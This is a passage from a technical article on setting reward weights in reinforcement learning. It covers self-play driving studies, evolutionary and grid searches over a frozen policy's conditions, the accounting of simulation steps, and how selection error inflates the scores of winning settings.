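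Other ways of stating a goal avoid some of these limits. A rule that maximises deliveries while using no more than 6 units of energy in any hour would select Steady. But a policy trained on weighted sums has no input for such a rule, and training a policy on the rule itself can be harder. Vamplew and colleagues show that a standard learning method can produce a needlessly slow policy in the spaceship task if it applies the 88% threshold at each decision. At the second planet, the pirate route meets the threshold and is faster than the safe one, so the agent takes it. To keep its overall chance of success high enough, it must therefore take the safe route on the way out. The resulting policy succeeds 90% of the time, the same as the best deterministic policy, but takes 19.9 units of time instead of 14.5. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*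 (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying goals and concludes that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

### Gigaflow: one network, many driving styles

All of this assumes a policy that has learned the best behaviour for every weighting. Real networks only approximate this, so we need experiments to find out how far their behaviour follows the weights. Some of the best evidence comes from simulated driving.

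*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy learned through self-play, in which agents interact with copies of themselves. Each simulated world held up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one network. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics cards.

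At the start of each episode, every driver received its own random reward weights, vehicle size and other characteristics. A driver's network took that driver's reward weights as input, but not those of the others. One of the main reasons for randomising the weights was to make each driver cope with traffic whose intentions it did not know. The table shows some of the ranges, and the setting that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues later used for safe driving.

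| Setting | Range in training | Safe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Off-road penalty | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Red-light penalty | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Discomfort penalty | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Weight on lane direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Preferred offset from lane centre | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |

These ranges are wide, and the weight on lane direction varies a hundredfold. The resulting driving styles formed a continuum. Some drivers were cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a very few would drive against traffic.

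To find out which settings mattered most, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of settings from the training ranges and ran each on several scenes from a driving benchmark. They clustered the resulting paths and looked for the setting that gave the most information about which cluster a path fell into. They then fixed that setting and repeated the analysis until they had the top six. In order, these were the preferred offset from the lane centre, how close the car had to get to its goal, the weights on staying centred and on comfort, and two settings for following the lane's direction. The effects made sense; for example, a driver with a low weight on lane direction would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it.

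The top two settings are targets inside a reward component, not weights. The penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights are not among the six, but they could still have an effect. A collision penalty, for example, may change behaviour only in the rare moments when a collision is possible, and those moments contribute little to a comparison of whole paths. The analysis shows which settings change ordinary driving, but not how well the safety weights work.

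With the safe setting, the policy drove about 3 million kilometres in simulation between incidents. The weights explain only part of this result, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also removed random disturbances from the vehicles' motion for this test, had the policy make decisions more than four times as often, and made each vehicle appear 10 centimetres larger on each side. They also gave every other driver the safe setting.

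### Does driving follow the weights?

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tested the link between weights and behaviour more directly in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. At the University of Tartu, they trained policies in a similar way on a detailed map of Tartu, where they eventually want to drive a real car. Their network had about 640,000 parameters, roughly a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. They recorded what happened to vehicles with different settings during the last 10% of training. Because the simulator assigns the settings at random, a difference in outcomes between vehicles with high and low weights is good evidence that the weight caused it.

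The weight on leaving the road ranged from 0 to 1. Vehicles with very low weights hit the road border more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 did not visibly reduce the number of hits any further. This was true even though, at weights of 0.5 and above, hitting the border also ended the vehicle's run, so that it lost all later rewards.

Sisask and colleagues suggest that a vehicle gains little by hitting the border, so a small penalty is enough to deter it. If they are right, the network has learned the weights properly, and the flat stretch is like the range from 0.6 to 1.33 in which the warehouse robot always chooses Medium. The remaining events would then come from limited skill, which raising the penalty weight after training cannot improve. But the event counts would also fit a network that never learned to distinguish a weight of 0.3 from a weight of 0.9.

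Collisions with other vehicles depended on both drivers. Pairs in which both drivers had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles involved had a weight below 0.1. If the weights are independent and uniform, only about 19% of pairs should include such a driver, so these pairs would be roughly four times as likely to collide as the rest. When one driver had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues attribute this to collision avoidance being cooperative. A high collision weight makes a car careful but gives it limited protection from a careless driver nearby.

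The preferred offset from the lane centre had the clearest effect. It ranged from 0.3 metres on one side to 0.3 metres on the other, and vehicles kept close to the offset they were given except near the right-hand limit, where the edge of the road probably left too little room. As in Gigaflow, this setting is a target rather than a weight. It specifies the desired result, and any error reduces the reward at every step. With a penalty weight, which sets only how bad an event is, the network receives feedback only when the event occurs.

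For their benchmark tests, Sisask and colleagues set all the reward weights to the highest values used in training. They still judged the rates of collisions and off-road driving too high for real traffic, partly because of flaws in the rewards themselves.

### What to measure before relying on a weight

A designer who wants to use a weight as a control should first vary it across its range with everything else fixed, and record the total of each reward component at each value. Comparing only a low and a high setting would not have revealed the flat stretch in the Tartu results, nor would it reveal a sudden jump such as the warehouse robot's change from Fast to Medium at 0.6, where a small adjustment cuts deliveries from 17 to 14.

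The measurements need to separate the effect of the weights from luck. *CounterPlay* (2026) has a suitable method, developed to find better responses to difficult traffic situations. It restores the simulator and every driver's memory to the same moment, then runs a frozen policy under its original condition and several others, from cautious to aggressive. All runs share the same random draws, goal and deadline, and only the driving-style weights change. The other drivers keep their own conditions but react to what happens, so the comparison includes the weights' effect on surrounding traffic.

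A simple calculation can then reveal some failures of learning. Suppose that the robot behaves as A at energy weight w, and as B at a higher weight w′. If each behaviour is the best possible at its own weight, then

D_A − wE_A ≥ D_B − wE_B  and  D_B − w′E_B ≥ D_A − w′E_A

Adding the two inequalities gives (w′ − w)(E_A − E_B) ≥ 0, so B cannot use more energy than A. If measured energy use rises when its weight rises, by more than chance could explain, the policy is not optimal for at least one of the two weights. The designer can also score each behaviour under the other's weights. If A earns more than B at w′, the policy can already produce a better response to w′ than the one it gives.

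These checks cannot explain a flat stretch, because a policy that ignores the weight passes them whenever one behaviour is best throughout. To find the cause, the designer has to train separate policies at two or three fixed weights within the stretch. If these behave differently and earn more reward than the conditional policy, the conditional policy has failed to learn the difference. This takes a lot of extra training, but a designer who will use only a few settings needs to check only those. For instance, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains its policy under random values of twelve weights and then always uses a single "careful-driver" setting. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses fixed settings to create three types of traffic.

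The tests should be run where the agent will work, with other people behaving realistically, since the Tartu collisions depended so much on the other driver. They should record the spread between runs as well as the average, because the average alone would make a mixture of two extremes look like moderate behaviour. Rare events require long tests. If the warehouse robot has no near misses in 1,000 hours, its true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. The operator has to count near misses separately at each energy weight, because none of the reward components records them.

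## Evolutionary search for the best weight setting

A designer with one weight to set can measure the policy's behaviour across the whole range and pick a value. With several weights the combinations multiply, and it is easier to let a program search. Wei and colleagues freeze the trained network and write the problem as

c* = argmax E[ F(π_c) ]

Here π_c is the frozen policy acting under condition c, F is the fitness measure, and "argmax" gives the condition with the highest expected score. The search space is much smaller than the space that training explores. The A3C policy for Walker2d has well over 100,000 network parameters, but with forward progress as the anchor, the search has to set only two weights.

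The search has to score every weight setting on the same measure, so it can't use the reward the policy earns under its own weights. The warehouse robot earns 11 at an energy weight of 0.5, 7 at a weight of 1 and 2 at a weight of 2, because a higher energy weight lowers the reward for everything the robot can do. A search on that score would cut the weight to zero regardless of what the operator wanted.

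*CounterPlay* tests this mistake. It replays a failed driving task under five driving styles, picks the best retry and trains the policy to imitate it. The final policy scored 66.6 on a driving benchmark when the search ranked retries by safe completion, harm to other vehicles and arrival time, and 63.4 when it ranked each retry by the reward for that retry's own style.

### One generation of the genetic algorithm

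Wei and colleagues call their method genetic programming, a name that usually refers to evolving computer programs. They evolve short lists of numbers, so "genetic algorithm" is the more usual term. The algorithm keeps a population of 50 conditions and repeats four steps:

1. It scores each condition by the fitness measure, the average distance over 50 runs of 1,000 steps.
2. It chooses parents by tournament: it draws a few conditions at random and the fittest of them becomes a parent. The best conditions of the generation, the elites, also pass unchanged into the next one.
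3. With probability 0.8, it recombines two parents by single-point crossover, which cuts both lists at the same place and swaps the ends.
4. With probability 0.1, it mutates a child by changing it at random.

Suppose two Walker2d parents are (0.5, −0.3) and (0.1, −0.9), where the first number sets the weight on staying healthy and the second the weight on control effort. Crossover gives the children (0.5, −0.9) and (0.1, −0.3). Scaled to the trained range of 0.8 to 1.2, the first child has a weight of 1.1 on staying healthy and 0.82 on control effort. The search runs for 30 generations and returns the best condition it found.

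Wei and colleagues chose this method because it assumes nothing about the shape of the problem. They write that it ensures a global optimum, which no search with 1,500 noisy evaluations can do. The method is also an odd choice for so few weights. Crossover only rearranges values already in the population, so after the first generation new values come only from mutation. If the mutation probability applies once to each child, mutation changes about five children per generation. The standard HalfCheetah reward has two components, forward progress and control effort, which leaves one weight to search. Crossover cannot split a single number, so the search tries only the first 50 settings and those produced by mutation, perhaps 200 different settings in 1,500 evaluations.

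### Longer distances in three running tasks

Wei and colleagues tested conditional versions of both A3C and DDPG on each of HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. As baselines, they trained ordinary policies with the same algorithms at the nominal weights, which they describe as already well optimised. The baselines and the conditional policies had almost the same network structure and training settings. In all three tasks, the conditional policy under its best condition travelled farther in 1,000 steps than the baseline, by a margin they call considerable.

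For Walker2d with A3C, they also plotted all the conditions tried up to generations 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30. The conditions gradually clustered in regions where the robot ran far. A larger weight on staying healthy combined with a smaller weight on control effort tended to make the robot run farther. This is plausible, since a walker that stays up keeps moving and a smaller penalty on motor use allows a stronger stride. The fitness measure does not penalise effort, so saving effort does not in itself improve a setting's fitness.

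The plots show several dense clusters, which Wei and colleagues interpret as likely local optima, meaning settings that beat all their neighbours but aren't necessarily the best overall. The clusters are weak evidence for this, because a genetic algorithm copies its successful members, and a dense cluster may consist of the descendants of one good early setting. Single-point crossover also reuses the same coordinates, which lines the points up in rows and columns, and chance variation in the scores can add false peaks. Testing evenly spaced settings the same number of times each would show whether the distance is lower between the clusters than within them.

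### How many steps the search used

A search that tries out conditions in the simulator uses experience that the baseline never gets. To compensate, Wei and colleagues trained the baselines for 30,000 extra steps. They don't show how they reached this figure, and multiplying out their own settings gives a far larger one:

30 generations × 50 conditions × 50 runs × 1,000 steps = 75 million steps

The true total for the search may be somewhat lower, because some runs end early when the agent falls and the program may have reused the elites' scores. A3C training took 810 updates of 50 × 2,048 steps, or about 83 million steps. By this count, the search used about nine tenths as many steps as training.

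DDPG collected experience 20,000 times during training, 100 steps at a time. It is unclear from the description whether 100 steps was the total across all 50 environments or the number run in each. If it was the total, training used 2 million steps and the search used 37 times as much experience. If it was the number per environment, training used 100 million steps and the search used three quarters as much.

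The figure of 30,000 steps could be the count for each environment, from 30 generations of 1,000 steps, if the 50 conditions of a generation ran in parallel, once each, in 50 environments. But this leaves out the 50 repeats behind every fitness score. It also counts steps in a single environment, while the 80 million steps that Wei and colleagues report for A3C training count all 50. If 30,000 steps is the total across environments, it is less than a third of one A3C update; if it is the count per environment, it is about 15 updates on top of the 810 in training.

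The shortfall may not have changed the result, because an agent that has stopped improving gains little from more training. Steps in the search also take less computation, since the network only acts and never updates. But instead of a longer run, the same budget would nearly have been enough to train a second A3C baseline from a different random start and keep whichever of the two travelled farther.

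*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2018) found that different random starts could lead the same Walker2d robot to hop on both legs, drag one leg or run normally. Some of these gaits coped better than others with changes in the environment. Wei and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated the training, so part of the difference between a baseline and a conditional policy could come from the gait each happened to learn.

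Other experiments account for the search's simulation steps more strictly. Yu and colleagues also searched over a frozen policy's inputs, but these described physical properties such as friction and body mass instead of reward weights. They trained the policy in one simulator, searched for its best input in another, and let every baseline continue training in the second simulator for as many steps as the search used. *CounterPlay* counts every simulated step towards a single budget of a billion, including steps in retries that the search rejects, and gives the competing methods the same budget. Its search and verification runs used 27% of the total.

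Even with equal step counts, the source of the gain would be unclear. The baseline learned to maximise the nominal reward, but Wei and colleagues judged it on distance. The search measured distance 1,500 times and kept the best result. Training under many weightings may also have helped by itself, before any search, as it did in work by Nauman and colleagues, where it raised nominal scores by around 10%. The missing control is the conditional policy's distance at the nominal condition, where every entry of c is zero. Comparing that distance with the baseline's would show the effect of conditional training, and the rest of the gain would come from the search. Training an ordinary policy at the weights the search found would separately show whether those weights make a better training reward or only bring out a good gait in one particular network.

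### Weights the policy never trained on

Wei and colleagues trained with conditions between −1 and 1, but let the search vary each entry of c from −2 to 2 for A3C and from −10 to 10 for DDPG. The table shows these conditions converted back into weights.

| Task | Weights in training | Weights in the A3C search | Weights in the DDPG search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah and Walker2d | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | −1 to 3 |
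| Ant | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Most of the search space therefore lay outside the training range. Walker2d has two weights to set, and the training range covers a quarter of the A3C search space and 1% of the DDPG one. If the DDPG search drew its first 50 conditions uniformly at random from the whole space, there is a 60% chance that none of them fell within the training range. Ant's standard reward has three weights besides the anchor, so the share covered falls to an eighth for A3C and a thousandth for DDPG.

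Wei and colleagues argue that a well-trained policy can generalise beyond its training range, so the best condition may lie outside it. This is reasonable for a condition of 1.2, but a control weight of −1 turns the penalty for effort into a reward. An agent trained on that reward would learn to strain its motors. The conditional policy never received such a reward, and nothing in its training connects the corresponding input, −10, with wasting energy. The network still produces a gait, but from an input ten times larger in magnitude than any condition it saw in training.

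How a network responds to such an input depends on its structure. The A3C policy uses tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, so units that depend strongly on the condition get stuck near their limits. The DDPG policy rescales the activity of each layer, so a very large condition can outweigh the robot's observations. Either effect could produce a faster gait by accident.

A designer who only wants distance may accept an accidental win, because the search measures distance directly rather than inferring it from the weights. But the winning condition then no longer describes a set of priorities, so a win at (10, −10) doesn't show that healthy should count for 3 and effort for −1. Wei and colleagues do not say where the DDPG winners lay, and their Walker2d plot shows only conditions between −1 and 1, so readers can't tell how much the untrained region contributed.

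Some related systems avoid the problem by restricting the policy's input. A behavioural foundation model is a policy pre-trained to serve a whole family of rewards, each of the form φ(s) · z, where φ is a list of features of the state and z is a task vector that the policy takes as input. The task vector therefore plays a similar role to the reward weights. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes how to search for the best z through interaction while the policy stays frozen. The system rescales every task vector to the same length before the policy receives it. A search can therefore change the direction of z, which sets the balance between the features, but can't give the policy a longer vector than those used in training. For a policy like that of Wei and colleagues, the equivalent precaution is to keep the search between −1 and 1. If the best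 conditions cluster near either limit, the designer can train again with a wider range.

### Searches that retrain for every candidate

The usual alternative to searching a frozen policy is to train a new agent for each candidate reward. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) did this for four simulated tasks: Ant, Walker2d, a humanoid that runs and a humanoid that stands up. The system trained up to 1,000 agents per search, 100 at a time, each with different weights on the standard reward components. It scored each agent on distance or height over 50 runs, then used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next weights.

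In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4 to write whole reward functions as program code. GPT-4 also performed mutation, by changing one component of a reward function, and crossover, by combining components from two. The researchers trained 16 policies in each of seven generations and based the fitness scores on people's comparisons of videos of the trained policies.

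Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for reward weights that change during training. The agents solved small grid puzzles with keys and doors. Besides the task reward, they earned bonuses for causing changes, visiting new states and getting near the goal. Each bonus had a separate weight at each of five points in training, so a candidate schedule was a list of 15 numbers.

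The table multiplies out the training steps, leaving aside the steps for scoring the trained agents.

| Search | Candidates | Steps per candidate | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, frozen A3C policy | 1,500 | 50,000, no training | 75 million, plus 83 million to train the policy once |
| Faust and colleagues, SAC algorithm | up to 1,000 | 2 million | up to 2 billion |
| Faust and colleagues, PPO algorithm | up to 1,000 | 19.8 or 158.4 million | up to 19.8 or 158.4 billion |
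| Hazra and colleagues, driving | 112 | 500,000 | 56 million |
| Hazra and colleagues, humanoid and robot hand | 112 | 5 million | 560 million |
| Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba | up to 180 | 500,000 or 2 million | up to 90 or 360 million |

If Wei and colleagues had trained a separate A3C agent for each of their 1,500 conditions, they would have needed about 124 billion steps, nearly 800 times what they used. This comparison slightly overstates the frozen policy's advantage, because nobody would test 1,500 candidates for two weights if each one required a training run. The other searches kept their totals down by testing few candidates, and the driving search by Hazra and colleagues took fewer steps than the frozen search. Steps are a poor guide to computing time, though. The driving agents learn from camera images, and each generation took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics cards, or two weeks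 for all seven. The humanoid and hand tasks took 24 hours per generation. Because the searches needed so much computation, Hazra and colleagues ran each one with only two random seeds.

Retraining can let a search go beyond what a frozen policy contains. The rewards in *REvolve* can include components that nobody listed in advance. A schedule of changing weights affects how an agent learns, so it has no counterpart once learning has finished. The gains can also be large. With SAC on the running humanoid, Faust and colleagues improved distance by 489% over a search of the same kind that tuned learning settings, such as the learning rate, and left the reward unchanged. With PPO, the gain on that task was 64%, but there was no gain over the tuned settings on Ant or the standing task.

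The weights that Faust and colleagues found for Walker2d complicate Wei and colleagues' lesson of "more healthy reward, less control cost", which is best taken as a description of one trained network. Relative to forward progress, the best SAC agent had a control weight of 2.1 and a healthy weight of 1.0, while the best PPO agent had 0.07 and 0.09. Both searches maximised distance with the same robot, yet the control weights differ by a factor of about 30, and neither pair combines a higher healthy weight with a lower control weight. Each pair is only the best result of its search, and many other settings may have scored nearly as well. Still, a good training reward evidently depends on the learner as well as the task, as it did in the early experiments of Singh and colleagues.

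Researchers are also tempted to test each candidate only once when testing takes a lot of computation. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba trained every candidate schedule with the same random seed, then retrained the winners with ten seeds. On one puzzle, the winning schedules from two algorithms, DE and L-SHADE, scored zero with seven of the ten seeds and averaged 0.27, while agents without bonuses averaged 0.87. The schedule from CMA-ES, another evolutionary method, averaged 0.90.

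Luck in the first draws probably explains the algorithms' different results on the easier puzzle better than Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's suggestion that CMA-ES and its relatives suit easier tasks. The best score stopped rising in the first population, before any evolution had taken place. CMA-ES and its relative xNES returned identical schedules, and DE and L-SHADE returned equivalent ones. On the harder puzzle, all four algorithms improved over several generations, and L-SHADE averaged 0.74, against 0.67 without bonuses. With ten seeds, that difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

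### Choosing a search method for a few weights

For one, two or three weights, few search methods do better than a plain grid. Wei and colleagues used 1,500 evaluations on Walker2d, enough to cover the same A3C search space with 38 evenly spaced values of each weight, about 0.02 apart. A nine-by-nine grid would take 4 million steps instead of 75 million. For the warehouse robot, trying 21 energy weights from 0 to 2 is enough to find all the behaviours it can choose. A grid also shows flat stretches, sudden jumps and separate peaks in the results, and the designer can take other measurements from the same runs.

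*CounterPlay* shows that searching even a very small grid can improve a policy considerably. Before any additional training, its driving policy scored 58.5 in the normal style, 69.9 in the aggressive style and 64.2 halfway between them. Switching from normal to aggressive therefore added 11.4 points, while a billion steps of further training added 8.1 in the normal style, bringing it to 66.6. At-fault collisions also rose with the switch, from 3.75% of tasks to 4.38%, which is easy to notice in a table with three rows. *CounterPlay* gives as its main limitation that the search can't find a useful style outside the five chosen by hand.

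Grids become impractical as weights are added. Ten values for each of six weights make a million combinations. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a common choice at this size. It draws candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them, moves the centre towards the best and adjusts the distribution's width and tilt. The tilt helps when weights interact. Suppose raising two weights together makes little difference but raising either alone does harm, so good settings lie along a diagonal. Single-point crossover of (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8) swaps their second values, giving (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.8), both far from the diagonal. CMA-ES learns to stretch its distribution along the diagonal.

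CMA-ES also works with small populations. Yu and colleagues used 4 + ⌊3 ln N⌋ candidates per generation for N inputs, which is 6 for two inputs and 13 for 25. They scored each candidate on only three runs, which makes the ranking noisier. In most of their tests the whole search took 30,000 steps, while Wei and colleagues used 50,000 to score a single condition.

With this budget, Yu and colleagues got a one-legged robot to hop in a new simulator when five or ten physical properties had varied during its policy's training. The baselines failed with the same number of steps. When only two properties had varied, the search failed too, probably because the policy had learned too few different ways of moving. The search's advantage was smaller on other robots. A policy trained to cope with any physics did about as well as the search on Walker2d, and one that estimated the physics from its observations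 did about as well on HalfCheetah. Only the search succeeded on every robot.

A single CMA-ES run can converge on a local optimum that isn't the best one, so it makes sense to use several runs when there are several good regions. *Combinatorial Optimization with Policy Adaptation using Latent Space Search* (2023) does this for policies that solve problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities. It divides the space of conditions into regions and starts an independent CMA-ES search at the centre of each. If the clusters on Walker2d are real local optima, the same approach would test each one.

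The starting point also matters when runs are scarce. *BFM-Zero* (2025) adapts a humanoid robot's policy to a new pose with the cross-entropy method, a simpler relative of CMA-ES that refits its distribution to the best candidates in each round. The search starts from the condition the system would have used by default. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) also starts from the default and gives each method 300 episodes, whereas the genetic algorithm of Wei and colleagues used up to 75,000 runs. For reward weights, the natural default is the nominal condition. Starting there also guarantees that the search scores the nominal setting, which gives the designer the missing comparison without extra runs.

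Bayesian optimisation suits cases where each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources, such as trials on a physical robot. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the scores of untested conditions and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries a condition with a high predicted score or high uncertainty. Faust and colleagues used a method of this kind because each of their evaluations was a full training run. In two of Yu and colleagues' tasks, Bayesian optimisation performed about as well as CMA-ES, but its results were noisier and refitting the model took extra computation. The usual models also assume that the score changes smoothly, so they poorly describe a policy that jumps from one behaviour to another at a certain weight.

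A genetic algorithm makes more sense when there are many weights, the simulator takes little compute and good settings may combine parts of other good settings. In Hazra and colleagues' driving task, crossover alone beat mutation alone, and the two together did best. Their candidates were programs with several components each, so crossover had useful pieces to exchange. Crossover could similarly exchange weights between settings for the game-playing agent, which has 18 style weights. Even three values per weight would give 387 million combinations, far too many for a grid search.

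## Why the winning setting looks better than it is

Every search program described so far keeps the setting with the highest measured score, and every measured score depends partly on luck. A robot that happens to start in a good posture runs farther, and averaging 50 runs removes only part of this effect. The setting at the top of a long list is usually both good and lucky, so it tends to score lower when rerun. This drop is the selection error, and it arises even when the fitness measure matches the intended goal exactly.

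### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied this effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, the recommended option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

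V_a − μ_a ≥ V_a − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because μ_b is at least as large as μ_a, and the second because V_a is at least as large as V_b. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate for b. Noise doesn't affect which option b is, so this error averages zero. The left-hand side, the winner's overestimate, must therefore average at least zero, and it averages more than zero whenever noise can give the wrong option the highest estimate.

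If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. This overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value, because errors then determine the winner less often. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they corrected the figure for three options spaced one standard error apart from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors.

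### A search over 1,500 settings

Suppose a search scores 1,500 settings, the number scored by the genetic algorithm of Wei and colleagues, and all of them are equally good. Each score is the average distance covered in 50 runs, and the distance in a single run has a standard deviation of 100. The standard error of each score is then 100/√50, or about 14. The largest of 1,500 independent normal errors averages about 3.4 standard errors, so the winner's score is about 47 too high on average.

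The overestimate grows slowly with the number of settings and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs per setting. Ten settings with 50 runs each give an overestimate of about 22. If a nine-by-nine grid used the same 75,000 runs as the genetic algorithm, each of its 81 settings would get about 926 runs, and the overestimate would be only about 8.

Usually some settings really are better than others. If their true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, and each measured score has standard error e, on average s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average setting is real. The table applies this formula to the same search.

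| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's measured lead | Real lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| 10 | 58 | 19 | 39 |
| 20 | 82 | 55 | 27 |
| 50 | 174 | 161 | 13 |

In the last three rows, the improvement is real but smaller than the search results suggest. The top-scoring setting is still the best choice in every row, as long as all the scores are equally noisy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the general point that picking the best option and estimating its value are separate tasks, and that uncorrected scores can work well for picking.

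### Shared seeds and lucky elites

The figure of 47 holds only if the errors are independent. Conditions of 0.50 and 0.51 usually produce almost the same gait. If the program tests both with the same 50 random seeds, the starting positions are the same and the errors are nearly the same, so the two conditions together count as little more than one draw. With fresh seeds for each setting, the errors are independent however close the settings are.

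Suppose shared seeds give the errors of any two settings a correlation of 0.75. Only a quarter of the error variance is then specific to each setting, and the overestimate falls from 47 to about 24. The rest of the error moves all the scores up or down together, typically by about 12. This shared error doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes the winner's score a less reliable guide to its performance on other seeds.

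The size of the error also depends on how the program scores elites carried into the next generation. If it keeps the old score, or repeats the same seeds in a simulator with no other randomness, a lucky elite stays on top until a better or luckier rival appears. If it draws new seeds and averages all the results, an elite that survives five generations has 250 runs behind it and a standard error of about 6. If it draws new seeds but uses only the latest results, it removes the old luck but adds new luck in every generation. Even if the last generation were 50 copies of one setting, each run on separate seeds, the best score would be about 32 too high.

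Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in a similar kind of search. They had a language model with fixed parameters rewrite its own instructions. Each generation produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a fixed set of selection questions. Hu and Tang then scored the results on 600 held-out questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final selection score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the held-out questions, depending on the task. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

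The results were worse when the search started from an instruction that was already good. In the first four runs on each of two tasks, searches with 16 questions had average reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. A search that starts from well-tuned nominal weights carries the same risk, because there may be little real improvement left to find.

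### The published comparison

Wei and colleagues compare the best condition of each generation with the ordinary policy. The distances they plot are the same 50-run averages that the genetic algorithm used to choose those conditions, and they report no separate test of the final condition. The baselines were not selected this way, so selection error favours the conditional policy in every task. Its consistent lead across tasks and algorithms is therefore not evidence against selection error.

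With 50 runs per score and 1,500 equally good settings, the highest score overestimates its setting's true average by about half the standard deviation of a single run, on average. If a conditional policy's lead is several times that, most of it must have another source, such as better weights or a luckier training run. Wei and colleagues don't report the spread between runs.

The fitness measure could make the error larger because it has no penalty for up to ten falls and is zero for more than ten. A setting that falls in 24% of its runs has about a three in ten chance of staying within that limit over 50 runs, and it then gets full credit for the distance covered in the runs without a fall. If the search tries many such settings, some will pass. A setting that passed this way would most likely score zero on 50 new runs.

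The size of the published gain is therefore uncertain, and so is which condition is best, since the winner's neighbours may be just as good. Selection error casts much less doubt on the finding that the condition changes how far the robot runs, because that finding rests on the whole population of settings. Running the winner and the nominal condition 1,000 times each on new seeds would have checked the gain directly in 2 million steps, less than 3% of what the search used.

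### Noise between training runs

In a search over a frozen policy, the only noise is variation between episodes. Showing that conditional training beats ordinary training also requires accounting for variation between training runs, which can be much larger.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the same algorithm on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard test found a statistically significant difference between the two averaged learning curves.

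Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, where most earlier papers had used three or five runs. They also found selection error in published comparisons, because some papers reported the highest score reached during training while others reported the score at the end. This choice changed the results by more than the real difference between the methods.

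More recent algorithms still have this problem. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. Only about a third of the resulting score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. On one task, 30% of PPO runs failed and the rest succeeded, so the result of comparing one run of each method could depend on whether one of them happened to fail. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% confidence interval around the final score was about 22% of the mean with five training seeds. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds.

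Extra tests of one trained policy can't replace extra training runs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 60 agents to find a ball in small grid worlds, half of them with a memory and half without, then tested each finished agent several more times. Between two tests of the same agents, the scores correlated at only 0.81 for those with memory and 0.70 for those without. Even so, most of the variation in final success came from real differences between training runs. Detecting a true gap of 5 percentage points between the two designs would take 43 training seeds with one test per agent, and 36 with three. Smaller gains take many more seeds to confirm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of 2 takes about 99.

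### Fresh runs for the finalists

The simplest remedy is to test the best few settings again on seeds that the search never used. In the worked example, 500 new runs for each of the top ten settings would take 5 million steps, 7% of the search, and reduce the standard error to 4.5. Choosing the best of the ten on these runs introduces a new selection error, which averages about 7 if the ten settings are equally good. The reported score should therefore come from a third set of runs, used only for the final winner. The nominal condition should run on the same seeds as the winner, so that the two share as much random variation as possible.

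A small test on unused questions gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the gain. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gains and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as many of the gains. Confirming candidates during the search did not help in their experiments. A rule that chose a rewrite on half the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half ended 1.6 points below simple selection, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

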